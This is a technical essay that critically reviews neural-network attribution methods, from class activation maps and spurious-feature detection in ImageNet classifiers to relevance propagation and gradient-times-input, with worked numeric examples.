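The error comes from enlarging the map. Stretching a 14 × 14 grid over 224 × 224 pixels gives each position a square 16 pixels wide. But each convolutional layer widens the patch of the image that a position depends on, and by the last convolutional layer of VGG16 the patch is 196 pixels wide. The lowest row of positions that the mask leaves connected is the fifth from the top. In the enlarged map, this row covers pixel rows 65 to 80, centred at about row 72. Its patch extends 98 pixels below that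 centre, to row 170, the last row above the dead zone.

HiResCAM correctly assigns zero to the bottom nine rows of hidden positions, which contribute nothing. The error comes only from reading those zeros as the contributions of the pixels underneath. In the two-position example, suppose the upper position's activation of 2 is the sum of 0.5 from a strip at the top of the picture and 1.5 from a strip in the middle, and the enlarged map draws the upper position over the top strip alone. The map then gives 2 to the top strip and 0 to the middle one, but blanking the top strip would lower the logit by only 0.5 and blanking the middle one would lower it by 1.5. Nearly every unit in a deep convolutional layer is a mixed unit with respect to image regions, and enlarging the map assigns all of its contribution to one region.

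The original CAM has this problem too. In a pooled network, the group scores are exact for sets of hidden positions, but those positions are mapped to pixels in the same way.

How much this matters depends on which pixels in a position's patch influence it most. Earlier work found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre of the patch along a bell curve. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore proposes spreading each position's score over the picture in that shape, instead of interpolating between neighbouring positions. This would have put some of HiResCAM's score into the 82 neglected rows, but it assumes that each position depends mainly on the pixels around its own centre.

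Zhang and Günther (2026) report in *FAME* that deep networks can violate that assumption. They choose one hidden position and alter the image in 500 small steps, each pushing the activations at that position towards zero. They take the position to depend on the pixels that change most. In a 101-layer ResNet given a photograph of a bear, some positions depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on most of the body and the background. In a fairly shallow face-recognition network, the positions in the top row depended on pixels near the top of the picture, but in two deeper networks they depended more on the middle of the face.

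Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type methods are unreliable for deep networks. A few pictures are enough to show that the assumption can fail, but not how often a map misleads people as a result. Their procedure could also miss pixels that matter only when they change a lot.

Earlier results fit the same explanation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the last few layers of GoogLeNet, the grid went from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 and the localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network classified images less accurately. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid. Removing layers also shrinks the patch of the image that affects each grid position, which may have helped as much.

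### Testing a map by changing the picture

The direct way to test whether a network relies on a region is to change the region's pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch at a time and recording the change in the class score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the patches. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods, though a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

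Occlusion may cause some of the disagreement. Zhang and Günther note that a black square adds sharp edges, which may be features of some class, and that a blurred patch may still contain enough information for a modern network.

The two kinds of map can highlight different places in individual images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined classifiers that detect defects on silicon wafers. On a wafer with a defect in the centre, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner for a DenseNet, while occlusion identified the centre. DenseNet is a pooled design, so if the map came from its last convolutional layer, the averaged coefficient can't have caused the disagreement, though the mismatch between positions and pixels could have. Grad-CAM's bright patch also stayed in nearly the same place whatever the class of defect.

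*CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods show this second symptom, producing nearly identical maps for different classes. One possible reason is that the maps include contributions that raise every logit equally. For a pooled network, subtracting one class's map from another's removes these contributions, as the logit difference does, and shows which positions favour one class over the other.

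Changing the picture is a much better way to check a map than comparing it with a second map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue images, recommends CAM for quick localisation in pooled networks and advises confirming the highlighted areas with a higher-resolution method, such as Grad-CAM, or with a pathologist's annotations. But in a pooled network, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is right. Annotations show where the disease is, so if the network relies on something else, such as a staining artefact, a correct map should differ from them.

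A map is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports the hypothesis that the first network used gender, although they could have found the same remedy by counting the men and women in the training images.

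Replacing the lowest 54 rows of the masked network's input with any other image leaves every logit unchanged, even where Grad-CAM highlights those rows. Replacing the 82 rows above them can change the predicted class, but HiResCAM scores those rows at zero.

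## Averaging contributions over an image class to find spurious features

To spot a shortcut like the hairstyles in the doctor-and-nurse network, someone has to look through many heatmaps and notice a pattern. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) averaged each hidden unit's contribution over a whole class, then had people inspect only the few units with the highest averages. They wanted to know whether a classifier recognises an object by the object itself or by its surroundings. They call a visual feature "core" for a class if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it often appears with the object but isn't part of it, like the fingers in photographs of band aids.

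The two input groups are therefore the object and the background. Audio and video had separate encoders, but nothing in an ordinary image classifier ties a hidden unit to the object or the background, so people have to assign each unit to a group by looking at what activates it.

### Mean activation times class weight

Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a pooled image classifier with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it. Earlier work had found that single units in such "robust" networks often respond to patterns that people can name.

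Let $P_c$ be the set of ImageNet training images that the robust network assigns to class $c$. The neural feature importance of unit $j$ for class $c$ is

$$\text{IV}_{c,j} = w_{cj} \, \bar h_j^{(c)}, \qquad \bar h_j^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|P_c|} \sum_{x \in P_c} h_j(x).$$

A unit's importance for a class is its average contribution to the class's logit over the images that the network assigns to that class, whatever their labels. The average for "drake" therefore includes geese misclassified as drakes and leaves out drakes misclassified as geese. All 2,048 importances plus the bias add up to the average logit over these images. Singla and Feizi kept the five units with the highest importance for each class.

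A unit can rank high because its weight is large or because it is active on most of the images. Here are two made-up units for the class "otter" and four images that the network calls otters:

| | Weight | Activations | Mean activation | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water unit | 0.5 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Whisker unit | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The whisker unit has four times the weight of the water unit. On the last image, the whisker unit contributes 6 and the water unit contributes 2. But the water unit has the higher average contribution because it is active on every image.

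An earlier method picked the units whose activations best predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that this method misses shortcuts that nearly always give the right answer. Importance doesn't have this problem because its formula doesn't use the correct labels.

### Asking people what a unit responds to

For each pair of a class and a unit, crowd workers saw the five images in $P_c$ on which the unit was most active, with heatmaps of where it was active. They also saw copies of these images that an algorithm had altered to raise the unit's activation. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority determined the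 label.

The wording of the question affected workers' answers. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked whether the feature was part of the object.

Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, mostly those with the highest or lowest accuracy, and workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 units spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so examining more units per class would probably have turned up more. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious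 units among 5,000, in 357 classes.

Five images are a small sample of a unit's behavior, so both studies checked whether the label held for more images. Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in each class that most activated a spurious unit. For 152 of the 160 units, workers agreed that the images with the highest and lowest activations in this set showed the same feature. With 260 images per unit, Singla and colleagues confirmed the labels of 96% of the core units and 87% of the spurious ones.

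The labels depend heavily on the heatmaps. When workers explained their answers, they mentioned the "highlighted" features more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times. As with class activation maps, a hidden position can depend on pixels well outside the area it covers on the heatmap, so a unit that seems to focus on the bird may also depend on the water around it. Singla and Feizi note that the method may also miss features without a location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

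### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

A label describes what a unit responds to. To find out whether networks rely on that part of the picture, Singla and Feizi added random noise there and measured the drop in accuracy. They scaled the unit's heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and used it as a mask $m$:

$$x' = x + \sigma \, (z \odot m),$$

where $z$ is random Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength, usually 0.25. They preferred noise to blacking out the region because ordinary networks have never trained on images with black patches. The networks they tested were also ordinary ones, without adversarial training.

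The most striking case was the class "drake". An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drake images correctly. Adding noise to spurious features such as the water lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to core features such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6.

However, a heatmap that covers a large area lets in more noise. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core features, so that the total change to the image was about the same, and report similar trends. That holds for "drake", where the drops were about 46 points for a spurious feature and 17 for a core one. For some of the other classes they list, the order reverses:

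| Drop in accuracy (points) | Core, σ = 0.25 | Core, noise matched | Spurious, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

For these three birds, the first comparison mostly reflected how much noise each region received.

The results support the ranking only weakly. The five units for "space bar", in rank order, gave drops in accuracy of 46, 37, 29, 15 and 25 points, which roughly follows the ranking. The spurious units ranked second, third and fourth for "soup bowl" gave drops of 46, 34 and 49. Rank predicts the drop poorly across classes, since noise on the top feature for "bullet train" lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and noise on the fifth for "sandbar" lowered it by 60. One reason is that the ranking comes from the robust network and the drops from an ordinary one. The drop also depends on how close the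 predictions already were to changing.

Singla and colleagues found further problems with the test. It measured core and spurious features on different images, the spurious masks were less reliable, and the two kinds of mask often overlapped. In their version, they merged the masks of an image's core units into one, enlarged it to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious. They then used the same images to measure accuracy with noise outside the merged mask (core accuracy) and with noise inside it (spurious accuracy).

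A network that tolerates noise well loses little in either case, so they divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy under noise:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{core}} - \text{acc}_{\text{spur}}}{2 \min(\bar a, 1 - \bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{core}} + \text{acc}_{\text{spur}}}{2}.$$

They call this relative core sensitivity and computed it for 42 networks, including these:

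| | No noise | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B, a transformer | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on captioned images | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

All 42 networks did worse with noise on the object than with noise around it. Singla and Feizi had found that the two kinds of noise caused similar drops in performance in four networks. The new result is good evidence that the core units, taken together, mark regions that matter to many networks. The experiment doesn't test the order of the units, because the core masks are merged, or the spurious units, because the noise outside the object covers everything there, whether or not any unit responds to it.

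They also used the masks in training. One ResNet-50 received noise outside the core mask in about half of its training batches, and a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels there. Its core accuracy averaged 63.9% over four runs, against 52.0% with ordinary training, and its accuracy without noise was slightly higher too (75.0% against 74.4%). Some of the gain may have come from training on the same kind of noise as in the test. With the gradient penalty alone, core accuracy rose only to 54.4%.

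### Sorting real photographs instead

Noisy images are unnatural, and some networks have trained on noise while others haven't, which makes it hard to compare them. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, raise both objections, and they also found the results sensitive to the noise settings. They used the labelled units to sort real photographs instead. If $S_c$ is the set of spurious units for class $c$, the spuriosity of an image is

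$$\frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{j \in S_c} \frac{h_j(x) - \mu_{cj}}{\sigma_{cj}},$$

where $\mu_{cj}$ and $\sigma_{cj}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation within the class. Otters in water end up at the top of the list and otters on land at the bottom.

They then compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest validation images in each of the 357 classes with a spurious unit. All 89 networks were less accurate on the images without the spurious features, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The gaps varied much more between classes than between networks, and the correlation between two networks' gaps across the classes averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the design of the network. The similarity between networks also makes it more reasonable to find the units in one network and apply the labels to others.

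But the two sets of photographs can differ in other ways. An otter on land may also be further from the camera or in an unusual pose, and either could lower accuracy without any reliance on water. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained only the output layer of five networks, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each class. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Retraining did not change the activations, so much of the gap came from the output weights, which the importance formula uses.

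In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that networks were less accurate on the images with the highest spuriosity than on those with the lowest. For "car wheel", the difference averaged 54.2 points. The spurious feature for that class is the body of the car, which is a core feature of several car classes. Some of these images are also ambiguous. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images in the top tenth for spuriosity contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth.

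### When the top units repeat each other

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object to treating each unit as a separate feature. Several of a class's top five units may respond to the same thing, which wastes the workers' time and leaves fewer units for other features. For "badger", three of the five units had exactly the same five most activating images. For "groom", four units responded to nearly the same content, yet workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. For "hummingbird", the top units did not capture the bird feeder, although about 15% of the training images show a feeder and another 15% show part of one.

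Their remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They apply it to the contributions, one class at a time. Let $\psi(x)$ be the vector of products $w_{cj} h_j(x)$ and $\bar\psi$ its mean over the training images labelled $c$. (The use of labels here makes little difference to the comparison, since Neuhaus and colleagues report that the top five units stay the same when the mean uses labels instead of predictions.) PCA gives perpendicular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1, and each image's deviation from the mean is a sum over them:

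$$\psi(x) - \bar\psi = \sum_l v_l \, \langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi, v_l \rangle .$$

Adding up the entries on both sides gives the logit again:

$$z_c = \beta_c + \langle \mathbf 1, \bar\psi \rangle + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf 1, v_l \rangle \, \langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi, v_l \rangle ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. So $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$, measured against the class mean, and the split is as exact as the one by units.

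Suppose two units respond to a bird's plumage and a third to the feeder, and the class has four images with contributions (5, 5, 0), (3, 3, 0), (5, 5, 2) and (3, 3, 2). The mean contributions are 4, 4 and 1, so the two plumage units rank highest. PCA combines the plumage units into one component, because they rise and fall together, and puts the feeder unit in another. The remaining component, the difference between the two plumage units, is always zero. On the third image, the plumage component adds 2 and the feeder component adds 1 to the class's mean total of 9, which gives 12, the sum of the image's three original contributions.

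On Singla and Feizi's own network, the components did cover more varied content. The images that most activated the top five components were less alike than those for the top five units by three measures of visual similarity, and fewer were identical. For "groom", three components picked out the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. But perpendicular directions don't guarantee different content, since two pairs of components for "lumbermill" largely repeated each other.

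To find spurious components, Neuhaus and colleagues used a different robust ResNet-50. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and altered a plain grey image to raise each component's contribution. They then showed people the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. They counted a component as spurious only if its image mainly showed something other than the object, its top training images and heatmaps agreed, and two people accepted it. This gave 322 spurious components in 233 classes, fewer than the 630 spurious units mainly because the criteria were stricter.

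### Photographs that show only the spurious feature

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent. To test this, they searched a collection of 9 million photographs for images that strongly activated a spurious component, and kept 75 for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that each image showed the feature without the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and flags without flagpoles. The network classified some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

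They score a network by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random image of the real object a higher probability for the class than a random image of the feature alone. A perfect network would score 1. Their robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, and ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, averaged 0.803. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the features, such as flags, have their own classes.

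A network with a high AUC can still mislabel many images. One scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs, which show handwriting and no quill. The photographs are a hard sample, though, because an image qualified only if at least two of four classifiers predicted the wrong class. The results therefore don't measure how often a network would label an ordinary photograph of a feeder as a hummingbird.

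Neuhaus and colleagues also subtracted the contribution of each spurious component from the network's logits wherever that contribution was positive. This raised the robust network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some improvement in AUC was almost guaranteed, because the components had helped to choose the test images. The researchers therefore collected 30 more photographs by hand, for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole", without using the network. The original network wrongly assigned 21 of them to the class they were collected for, and the corrected network did so for 7. This is stronger evidence than the noise tests that the contributions identify features the network uses, because the experiment changed specific contributions and used ordinary photographs.

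### What a class mean hides

An average can hide a feature that appears in only a small part of a class. Suppose the bird feeder contributes 4 to the logit in 15% of the images and 0 in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a unit that contributes 1 in every image. Ranking by variance puts the feeder first, with a variance of about 2.0 against 0. But if the feeder contributed 4 in every training image of the class, its variance would be 0 and PCA would find no feeder component, while its mean would be 4.

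Averaging can also hide the causes of errors. Suppose the network assigns 1,300 images to "airship", 50 of them wrongly, and a unit for cloudy sky contributes 5 to the wrong ones and 0.5 to the others. Its average contribution is 0.67, which doesn't show that it may be causing the mistakes. The mean also excludes images that the network wrongly leaves out of the class. Because the ranking keeps the sign of the contribution, a unit that pushes real members out of the class comes last.

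In a separate analysis of 324 classes with both core and spurious units, Singla and colleagues compared images that the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it correctly assigned. In 84 classes, the wrong images had more active spurious units and less active core units, as when a cloudy sky led the network to call a fireboat an airship. In 17 classes it was the other way round. For example, the network recognised a matchstick lying mostly outside the picture by its flame, a spurious feature. The network might make more mistakes in those classes without the spurious features.

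A class mean also can't show whether a unit contributes more to that class than to others. The lists for the 1,000 classes have 5,000 places in total, but the network has only 2,048 units, so many units must appear in several lists. One unit that responds to mountains is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley".

Subtracting a unit's average weight over all classes removes only what the unit adds to every class equally, so the water unit's score would barely change if few classes have much to do with water. If its average weight were −0.01, its importance for "otter" would rise from 2.0 to 2.04. But if "beaver" also has a weight of 0.5 for water, the unit doesn't help separate otters from beavers, which would be visible only in the difference between those two logits.

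## Tracing contributions back through every layer of a small network

In a small network that reads a table, we can calculate which columns each hidden unit's contribution comes from, whereas in the image classifiers people had to look at pictures to decide which hidden units belonged to the object and which to the background. Each hidden unit starts from a weighted sum of the layer below, so we can divide its contribution among its inputs, then divide theirs, and continue down to the columns of the table. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) proposes such a procedure, called NNexplainer.

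### Shares carried from layer to layer

Suppose a unit has inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and let $z = \sum_k x_k w_k$. Input $i$ has the share $x_i w_i / z$, and the shares sum to 1. If the unit outputs $f(z)$, input $i$ is responsible for

$$c_i = \frac{x_i w_i}{z} f(z) = x_i w_i \, \frac{f(z)}{z} .$$

Oh calls the ratio $f(z)/z$ the transformation rate and sets it to 0 when $z = 0$. For a ReLU unit, the rate is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if the unit is off. The next layer multiplies each $c_i$ by the unit's outgoing weight, sums the results over all units and multiplies the sum by its own rate.

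Oh's worked example has four inputs, two ReLU units and an output that weights them by 0.3 and 0.5:

| | $x_1 = 0.6$ | $x_2 = 0.5$ | $x_3 = 0.5$ | $x_4 = 0.1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × weight, first unit | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Input × weight, second unit | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.078 | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.229 |

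The last row is 0.3 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, since both units are on. (The example prints 0.315 for $x_3$, evidently a slip for 0.135, because with 0.315 the scores would sum to 0.409.) This case is easy because zeroing any one input leaves both units on, so the output falls by exactly that input's score. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same four numbers.

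In another of Oh's examples, an input's score is much larger than the effect of removing it. The inputs are 6, 6 and 10. The first hidden unit weights them by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, the second by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the output weights the two units by 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sums are 3.4 and −1.2, so the second unit is off. The scores are 0.24, −0.48 and 1.6, which add up to the output of 1.36. But setting the third input to zero turns the first unit off and the second one on, and the output falls by only 0.28, to 1.08. That is about a sixth of the third input's score. The scores leave out the second unit because it is off, even though the third input keeps it off.

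### Biases and activation functions

Oh's algorithm takes a list of weight matrices but no biases. There are at least three ways to apply it to a network with biases, and they give different answers. In the network with three hidden units from the first section, the mixed unit is $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Its bias is −1, so at $a = b = 1$ its weighted inputs sum to 2 but its activation is 1.

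| Treatment of the bias of $h_3$ | Rate of $h_3$ | A | B | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 2/2 | 5 | 2 | none | 7 |
| Spread over the inputs | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Scored as an input of its own | 1/1 | 5 | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |

In the second row, the output's own bias of 0.5 stays separate. Leaving biases out can also make a unit appear on when it is off. At $a = b = 0.4$ the mixed unit is off, but without its bias it would be on, which would add 1.2 to each input's contribution.

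Oh reports that the scores in the paper's main test add up to the prediction. So either that network had no biases, or the software spreads the biases over the inputs in a way the published algorithm doesn't describe.

The rate works for any activation function, at least formally. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that for ReLU and tanh, the rate is the function's average slope between 0 and $z$. This isn't true for a sigmoid unit, which outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$, so its rate grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. For classifiers, Oh skips the final softmax and explains the logits, because probability-scale scores would be too small to read.

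### The price of one house

Oh tested the method on the Boston housing data, which describe each district by 13 columns such as the average number of rooms, the pupil-teacher ratio and the crime rate. The network used leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero, and its predictions of the median house price were off by about \$2,330 on average. For one district it predicted \$29,060. These are the largest scores, in thousands of dollars:

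| Rooms | Pupil-teacher ratio | Column based on the Black share of residents | Age of homes | Distance to jobs | Lower-status residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.67 | −24.98 | 20.61 | −13.05 | −10.33 | −8.56 |

All 13 scores sum to 29.06, but the score for rooms alone is more than twice the price. If we read that score as the effect of removing the rooms, the price without them would be about −\$43,000. The reference value is zero, and Oh had rescaled the columns to run from 0 to 1, so zero presumably stands for the smallest number of rooms in the data. The column for whether a district borders the Charles River scores exactly 0 because this district does not border it, which the data code as 0. That score depends on the coding, as the gender score does in Chen and colleagues' example.

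In a separate test, shuffling the column for lower-status residents raised the network's average error by \$3,000, more than shuffling any other column, though that column has only the sixth-largest score here. The two results are compatible because the shuffling test measures errors over many districts, while the scores here describe one prediction measured against zero.

Oh also trained a second network to imitate a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the forest's. For the same district, the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price. Oh takes this as a sign that forests and neural networks use different rules. But the scores could also differ between two neural networks that make similar predictions. Training the original network again from different starting weights would help separate these explanations.

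Oh compares NNexplainer with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so they can give different answers when run twice, while NNexplainer always gives the same one. That repeatability is convenient, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct. The referees asked for more datasets, statistical evidence of stability and deeper tests of accuracy, according to PeerJ's *Review History*, and the journal accepted the paper after one revision. Oh's software lets the user move a slider for any column and see the new price, so a better test would be to check whether the price changes by as much as the scores suggest.

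### Multiplying the weights alone

Ecologists had already been scoring the inputs of small networks for years, often without using the inputs' values. The connection weight method multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the results. For a network with several layers, as Koenen (2023) explains in *Package ‘innsight’*, this means multiplying the weight matrices and ignoring the activation functions between them. Garson's algorithm, an older method, uses the sizes of the weights but ignores their signs, so opposing paths can't cancel.

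An earlier review had compared eight methods on real ecological data, where nobody knew the true importance of each variable. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking with the true one. The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and was the only one that consistently ranked every variable correctly. Garson's algorithm, which was the most popular method in ecology, performed worst.

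Later simulations reached different conclusions. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) reports that randomising one input at a time ranked the variables at least as well as connection weights did. Fischer (2015) argues that most earlier comparisons share methodological flaws, and finds Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in every simulated sample. Which method performs best evidently depends on the data and the simulation's design, so 0.92 is not a general measure of accuracy.

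The weights can't show whether a unit is ever active. In the network with three hidden units, the connection weight of $b$ is $-1 + 3 = 2$. But when $a + b$ is below 1, the mixed unit is off and raising $b$ lowers the logit. If this holds for every row of the data, the score always has the wrong sign. Cancellation causes a second kind of error. The network $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, so its output depends entirely on $x$, but the connection weight of $x$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. Multiplying the connection weight by the input's value, as Koenen's software allows, fixes neither problem.

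### Contribution propagation and relevance propagation

*Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) traces contributions through the units that were active. Its image classifiers alternate between layers that compare patches with stored patterns and layers that keep the maximum of several values. A linear classifier without a bias makes the decision, so each top-level feature's contribution is its weight times its activation. The method then works backwards, dividing each unit's contribution among its inputs. A unit that takes a maximum passes its whole contribution to its largest input, while a unit that compares patterns passes most of its contribution to the inputs closest to the stored pattern.

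They require every share to lie between 0 and 1, so contributions can't grow as they are traced back through the layers. But this also means an input can never contribute negatively to the unit it feeds.

They first trained a classifier to tell an L shape from an inverted L, using one stored pattern for each. In pictures that contained both, the method marked the right pixels as evidence for each class. On photographs of chairs and dalmatians, the classifier was 94% accurate, but in 5 of 60 test images the background seemed to contribute more than the object. They judged this by eye and didn't alter the backgrounds to see whether the answers changed.

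Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, allowed negative shares. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output as the "relevance" of the top unit and passes it down so that each layer's total stays the same. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the basic rule sends input $i$ the amount

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k ,$$

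where $a_i$ is the input's activation, and each input adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds. These are Oh's shares. Ancona and colleagues show that the rule multiplies each input by the weights and the ratios $f(z)/z$ along every path, then adds up the paths. NNexplainer computes the same sum from the input upwards, so apart from biases it is the 2015 rule in a different order.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

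For ReLU networks we can go further. Let $z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk} + b_k$, and count the bias $b_k$ as the contribution of an extra input that is always 1. Suppose that each unit in one layer has relevance $R_k = a_k \, \partial y / \partial a_k$, its activation times the derivative of the output. That is true at the output, where the relevance is $y$ and the derivative is 1. The layer below then has

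$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k} \, a_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k} = a_i \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{ik} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k} = a_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} .$$

The second step works because $a_k / z_k$ is 1 for a ReLU unit that is on, and a unit that is off has no relevance to pass down. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives $x_i \, \partial y / \partial x_i$ at the input, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016. The argument also works for leaky ReLU, so Oh's housing scores are gradient times input, apart from any difference caused by how the biases were handled.

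The biases make up the difference between the sum of the scores and the output. Each bias receives relevance but has no lower layer to pass it to. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) calls this relevance "trapped". It accounts for the gap that gradient times input left in the network with three hidden units. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the ratio is no longer 1 and the equivalence fails. The equivalence also fails for other versions of relevance propagation, such as one that keeps only positive relevance, described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

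### Dividing by a sum close to zero

Take a unit with inputs of 1 and 1 and weights of 1 and −0.99. The weighted sum is 0.01, so the shares are 100 and −99. The damage depends on what we multiply these shares by:

| Unit | Output | First input | Second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 | none |
| ReLU, bias of 2 scored separately | 2.01 | 1 | −0.99 | 2 |
| ReLU, bias of 2 spread over the inputs | 2.01 | 201 | −198.99 | 0 |
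| Sigmoid, no bias | 0.5025 | 50.25 | −49.75 | none |

In the first two rows, the small sum cancels the large shares, so the scores are harmless. In the last two, the divisor is close to zero but the output is not. Raising the second input from 1 to 1.02 makes the weighted sum slightly negative. The sigmoid's output barely moves, to 0.4976, but both scores change sign, to about −50.8 and 51.3. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation failed on digit classifiers with sigmoid units, concentrating the attribution on a few pixels, and they suspect this division is the cause.

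The usual remedy adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator's absolute value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies relevance propagation to a simulated chaotic system, uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and notes that this damps units with small weighted sums. In the first row of the table, this setting would shrink the scores from 1 and −0.99 to about 0.09 and −0.09. But removing the second input would raise that unit's output from 0.01 to 1, so the damping hides a large effect. For ReLU networks, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing gradient times input directly, which gives the result for $\varepsilon = 0$ without division.

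### Scores that add up to the output

Attribution methods are often promoted for their completeness, meaning that their scores sum to the prediction. Checking the sum helps catch arithmetic mistakes, but a correct sum is weak evidence that any one score is right. Giving each of the 13 housing columns an equal share, about \$2,235, would also add up to \$29,060.

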